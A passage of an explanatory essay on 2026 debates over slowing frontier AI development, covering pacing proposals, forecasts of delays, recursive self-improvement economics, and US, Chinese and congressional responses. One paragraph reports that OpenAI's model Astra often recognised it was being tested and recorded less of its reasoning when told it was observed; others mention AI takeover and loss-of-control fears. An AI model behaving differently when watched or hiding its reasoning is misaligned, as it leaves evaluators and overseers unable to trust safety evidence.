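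Amodei answered the charge of self-interest in October, after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, that seemed to contradict Anthropic's stated aims. Amodei listed choices that had lost the company money or time. Anthropic had refused to sell to companies based in China, given 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, and held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

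By Amodei's account, a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes win customers, so a modest delay can be both sincere and good for business. Commercial interest explains the form of the proposals better than their timing. Both companies want rules that would apply to their rivals, and both intend to keep building more capable models. A wish to please investors explains less well why more than a thousand employees asked for pacing in July, or why OpenAI stopped work on its best models in September.

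The strongest evidence that Anthropic wanted less than it said in public is a draft bill it had given to a few congressional offices, which Politico reported on in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team, answered that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new for it to know whether they could become law. In a reply that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and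 leave states free to go further in most areas, but he did not offer a bill to do this.

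## How researchers, campaigners and governments answered in 2026

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied to Amodei's second essay the day after it appeared. He called it a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough, and estimated that its measures would gain little time. Other critics thought the laboratories were asking for too much. Some economists doubted that AI was close to a runaway cycle of self-improvement, and some academics suspected that a slowdown would mostly protect the companies proposing it. President Trump refused any slowdown, and China's government suspected that the plan was aimed at China.

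### How much time the measures would gain

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated delays to two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and could therefore do all of a company's AI research. The second is AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the first milestone would arrive about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues in the meantime.

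These figures are medians of wide distributions from a computer model that the group built to forecast AI progress. Nobody has measured the effect of a waiting period in practice. Lifland assumed that the 60 to 90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could use minor upgrades at once and the real delay would probably be shorter. But Lifland also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pretraining.

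In these results, the first milestone slips by about the length of the wait and the second by nearly twice that. If longer waits followed the same pattern, which Lifland does not claim, delaying the second milestone by the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would take a wait of roughly 6 to 14 months. The nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggested in the summer is within that range. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is well short of it, though an agency could extend the wait under his plan.

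### Whether a year or two is enough

Lifland and Amodei want different things even though both expect very powerful AI soon. They disagree about how long it would take to make such AI safe. Amodei writes that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he says little about international agreements in his second essay. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland does not believe that anyone is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research, and he thinks getting there would take many years of slowdown.

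America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. According to thezvi, Amodei thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to hold China back. Which conclusion is right depends on how much safety work is left, and neither man has a measurement of that. If it takes one more year, a country that is six months or a year ahead can do much of it alone, but if it takes ten, a lead of that size is not enough.

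Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Within Lifland's own group, forecasts do affect recommendations. In August the AI Futures Project was confident that companies should slow down sharply once one of them had something close to an automated coder. Its members disagreed about whether to start slowing down immediately, partly because their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group then revised its timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic, and by December Lifland was describing support for an early pause as the group's shared view. The summer's incidents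 and the laboratories' own requests may also have influenced the group, but the sequence is what one would expect if forecasting an earlier date leads people to call for a slowdown sooner.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, also published new predictions after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. thezvi thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns equally against plans that need time beyond 2027 and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

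### Limits on computing power, on new models and on risk

Anthropic and OpenAI proposed thresholds that a company may pass only with sufficient safeguards. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, by reserving most of their computing power for customers and published safety research. Under its proposal, a company could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on its customers' data, because otherwise work done for customers could help it build its next model.

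Under this plan, the company has to publish its safety research so that no official has to decide what counts as safety. A company that labelled ordinary capabilities research as safety research would pay for the computing and give the results to its competitors. But companies would also hesitate to use their best code in experiments they had to publish, which might make the safety work less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a small share, around 5%, and adjusting the rules before raising it.

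A fixed cap causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with alignment. A waiting period fits this better, because it slows a company only a little while AI contributes little to research, and much more once AI does most of the research. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research very much can therefore accept a waiting period as nearly harmless, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion can support it as a way to slow that down. They do not have to agree on a forecast, but an auditor has to recognise when a model is doing AI research.

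A safety threshold would require a company to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run scheme of this kind would be ideal, because it rewards companies for safer designs and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the group also listed weaknesses. Assessors must estimate a danger that nobody can measure, while the companies press them for a favourable answer, and a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. It is easier to prove that a company has broken a limit on computing power. By December the group had argued that safety thresholds were the wrong way to slow AI down for now.

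Tests of OpenAI's model Astra give another reason for caution. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez says Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If the leading developers cannot produce reliable evidence, a threshold that depends on it will stop either everything or nothing, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

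### To stop alone or only together

MIRI, which drafted a treaty against superintelligence in 2025, wants development to stop. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, explained the institute's position in November to TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State. He said that companies are trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely". He expects the result to go "catastrophically wrong" if they succeed with current methods, and his argument does not depend on when they do.

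Scher also cited AI Impacts' survey, saying that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". This somewhat overstates the result, because the survey question also covered a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Lifland names both MIRI's treaty and his own group's *AI 2040* plan as acceptable deals with China, but the two organisations' goals differ more than this suggests. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Daniel Kokotajlo says his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want people to enjoy the abundance AI could bring. Their plan would pause development for a couple of years and then continue it under supervision.

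Campaigners who want a worldwide pause also disagree about what to ask of a single company. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, describes one such dispute. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, criticises a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which worried companies would stop work, worried employees would resign and worried countries would ban AI development, whatever anyone else did. Alexander supports a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, people's safety would depend on how careful the leading companies are, and they would be less careful if their most worried staff had left.

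thezvi answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks resignations obviously work as warnings. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September and told the BBC that "we could all die in the immediate future" if companies did not slow down, and his warning reached people who had never followed the subject.

OpenAI's founders used a version of this argument to justify building first. Alexander's case is stronger if a treaty is unlikely and careful companies can make AI reasonably safe under competitive pressure. If alignment is nearly hopeless without a worldwide pause, a careful employee achieves little by staying, so the world loses less if that employee resigns.

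### How strong is the feedback?

Much of the urgency in 2026 came from signs that AI was speeding up AI research. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated from the data in September that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he was not convinced that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

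The economist Noah Smith, whose blog Noahpinion carried Naam's essay, sums up the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam had argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability sped up research less than the last. He also argued that further acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the one before.

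METR's November report weakens Naam's last argument, at least for Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as before. It weakens his other arguments less, because an explosion requires each round of research to be faster than the one before, and AI can double the speed of research once without causing that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the difference in a formula. Its nine authors come from METR and six American universities. They start with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that efficiency rises by 1%. Let *a* be the percentage by which this directly speeds up the discovery of further improvements, and *b* the percentage by which it raises the abilities of AI models. Let *c* be the percentage by which discovery speeds up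 when those abilities rise by 1%. With the number of researchers and chips held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows by a steady percentage each year. If it is lower, growth slows unless companies add people or chips. Good ideas become harder to find, so *a* is well below 1 in most industries, and AI's contribution has to make up the difference. With invented values of 0.4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, a 1% rise in the models' abilities would have to speed up discovery by more than 1.2% to bring the total above 1.

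Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Ideas might become harder to find faster than the machines improved, experiments might have to wait for chips, or good training data might run short. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become very good at the narrow skills that improve AI without advancing as fast at other valuable work. In that case, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would be right about the economy even if research inside the laboratories accelerated.

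Cunningham and colleagues compared the formula with data, measuring ability on Epoch AI's index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and 15% gains by about 4.

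On this estimate, less than a doubling of the current return on each point would be enough, while Naam thought the feedback had to be five to ten times stronger. They may be measuring strength somewhat differently, but the gap is large enough to matter for policy. The 9% figure is also uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, which they judge poorly. METR gave such reports little weight in its study of Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising lately, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

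Waiting for visible signs of an acceleration may not help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones over successive generations of models. It could pass 1 before anyone noticed AI research accelerating, just as an outbreak can be growing while cases are still few. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1 if companies keep adding chips, so METR's result doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

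Some people still think a sudden change is likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where within three years AI went from adding unreliably to reportedly solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. He says both fields reward persistently trying many fairly easy ideas. But many AI experiments need large numbers of chips, while a mathematical proof needs few resources beyond thinking.

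Smith calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion, but he still thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. Someone with that fear has reason to want better security around biological laboratories, even if AI never builds its own successor.

### Preparing without a forecast

Smith described this fear in his introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay by Fist and Khan, two policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist and Khan examined the July letter, which more than 1,300 laboratory staff had signed by then. They read it as claiming that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should prepare a way to slow it down. They found good evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but were less sure how much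 automation would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures that would do little harm if fears about AI proved wrong. A measure qualifies only if it targets activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, barely slows the spread of existing AI, does not penalise the more cautious companies and countries, and does not create a new regulator that could be misused. If AI development had to be slowed, the government would first define danger thresholds. A company that crossed one would then have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of the AI it already had.

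This approach is close to what Toby Ord's broad timeline implies, because it prepares for early AGI without assuming it will happen. Preparation also has a political purpose, as Fist and colleagues worry that without it, a public backlash could produce crude rules such as broad bans on new data centres.

### Critics who ask who would gain

Academic critics paid more attention to the companies' interests than to their forecasts. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reprints an article from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. It appeared three days after Amodei's first essay. The article warns that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, particularly Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A slowdown might also delay stricter laws and give the laboratories time to make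 money from models that had cost them enormous sums. If progress stalled for lack of data and data centres, the laboratories could give safety as the reason.

METR's later findings count against the last suspicion, since they show that Anthropic sped up shortly before it announced its delay. The warning about smaller competitors is harder to dismiss. The academics still want governments to limit AI, however. They use Boeing's 737 Max to show how competition defeats self-regulation, and they want governments to control the scarce chips and large data centres that AI needs. MIRI's treaty would also rely on controlling chips and data centres.

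Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will receive nearly all their information through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to limits on powerful models for a similar reason. All three think AI will change the world more slowly than the laboratories expect, but they would worry just as much about a monopoly if AGI arrived next year.

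American competition law creates a related problem for the companies. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Laboratories that want to slow down together may therefore need government permission or a new law.

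Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in 2023. This division narrowed in American politics during 2026. The writer Jasmine Sun recalls in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that much of the left had distrusted safety campaigners as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the AI companies. Then public anger about data centres coincided with news of the Hugging Face attack. Sun gives Senator Bernie Sanders much of the credit for persuading the left that AI risk was more than marketing.

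### What rival scientists could agree on

In late September, senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other organisations published a joint paper. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they warned that automated AI research and recursive self-improvement might be imminent and could cause people to lose control over the future. They asked the government to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies. Exame reported in September on what appears to be the same paper, which it said had more than 20 authors. Its report mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

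Agreeing to ask AI companies for information was easier than agreeing to limit the speed of development. Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan had both wanted companies to disclose how they use AI internally, although they disagreed about nearly everything the disclosures might show. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Those figures would help both people who fear an intelligence explosion and people who doubt there will be one.

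Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up their own standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could spread good practice, but the companies would be free to ignore it. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

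### Washington's goal is to stay ahead

President Trump rejected Amodei's call within two days. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China and said "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. His administration's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

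None of this depended on a predicted date for AGI. Someone who shares Trump's goal may want to speed up development if they come to expect AGI sooner, because a lead of a few months matters more when AGI is close.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions Sacks's assumption that China would keep its pace if America slowed. Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the output of American models, copy proven methods, and benefit from leaks and theft. If American companies held back new models, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Limiting the computing power used for AI research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, since America has far more chips. The United States could then regulate without waiting for a treaty. But nobody has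 tried this, and Chinese companies might find their own methods once they had less to copy.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord is closest to Amodei's first step, outside scrutiny, and omits the limits on pace in his second. It suited Trump, who did not want to slow AI development, and companies that had already promised to admit evaluators. TVW describes another voluntary arrangement, under which intelligence agencies may examine frontier models before release. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The name uses the laboratories' term for their goal, but Trump had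 not agreed to their request.

Trump had also signed orders to limit what states could do. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Like the companies' own frameworks, the law doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept a different policy for its real decisions. If he is right, developers can easily treat a duty to publish as a formality.

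### Beijing's suspicion and the dialogue

Amodei had written that America and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's government called the proposal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* went further and accused the Americans of using technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" to hold back China's development.

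China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei was asking it to accept a common limit while his plan would keep China behind. The AI Futures Project's approach is more likely to reassure China, since the United States would pause first, but it would also put more of the risk on Americans.

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after Trump met Xi Jinping in late September. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. Neither government promised to slow AI development, but governments can share news of accidents even if they disagree about when, or whether, AGI will come. In their IFP report, Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance. That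 would meet one condition for the treaty Lifland wants, but would not commit anyone to signing it.

### A new Congress

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. It is the measure closest to what campaigners want, combining the ban proposed in the 2025 statement against superintelligence with the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

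The November elections made some legislation more likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. In it, Rob Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Trump's party. In polls he cites, 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed development, with little difference between the parties. AI researchers had been more evenly divided in 2024, when about a third preferred slower progress.

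Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin doubts that they would for a strong bill on AI alone at today's level of concern.

He thinks measures that both parties already like have a better chance, such as tighter controls on chip exports and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. Congress could also require companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. Companies with weak security would then have to pause, and a senator could vote for the rule out of concern about China without believing that AGI is near.
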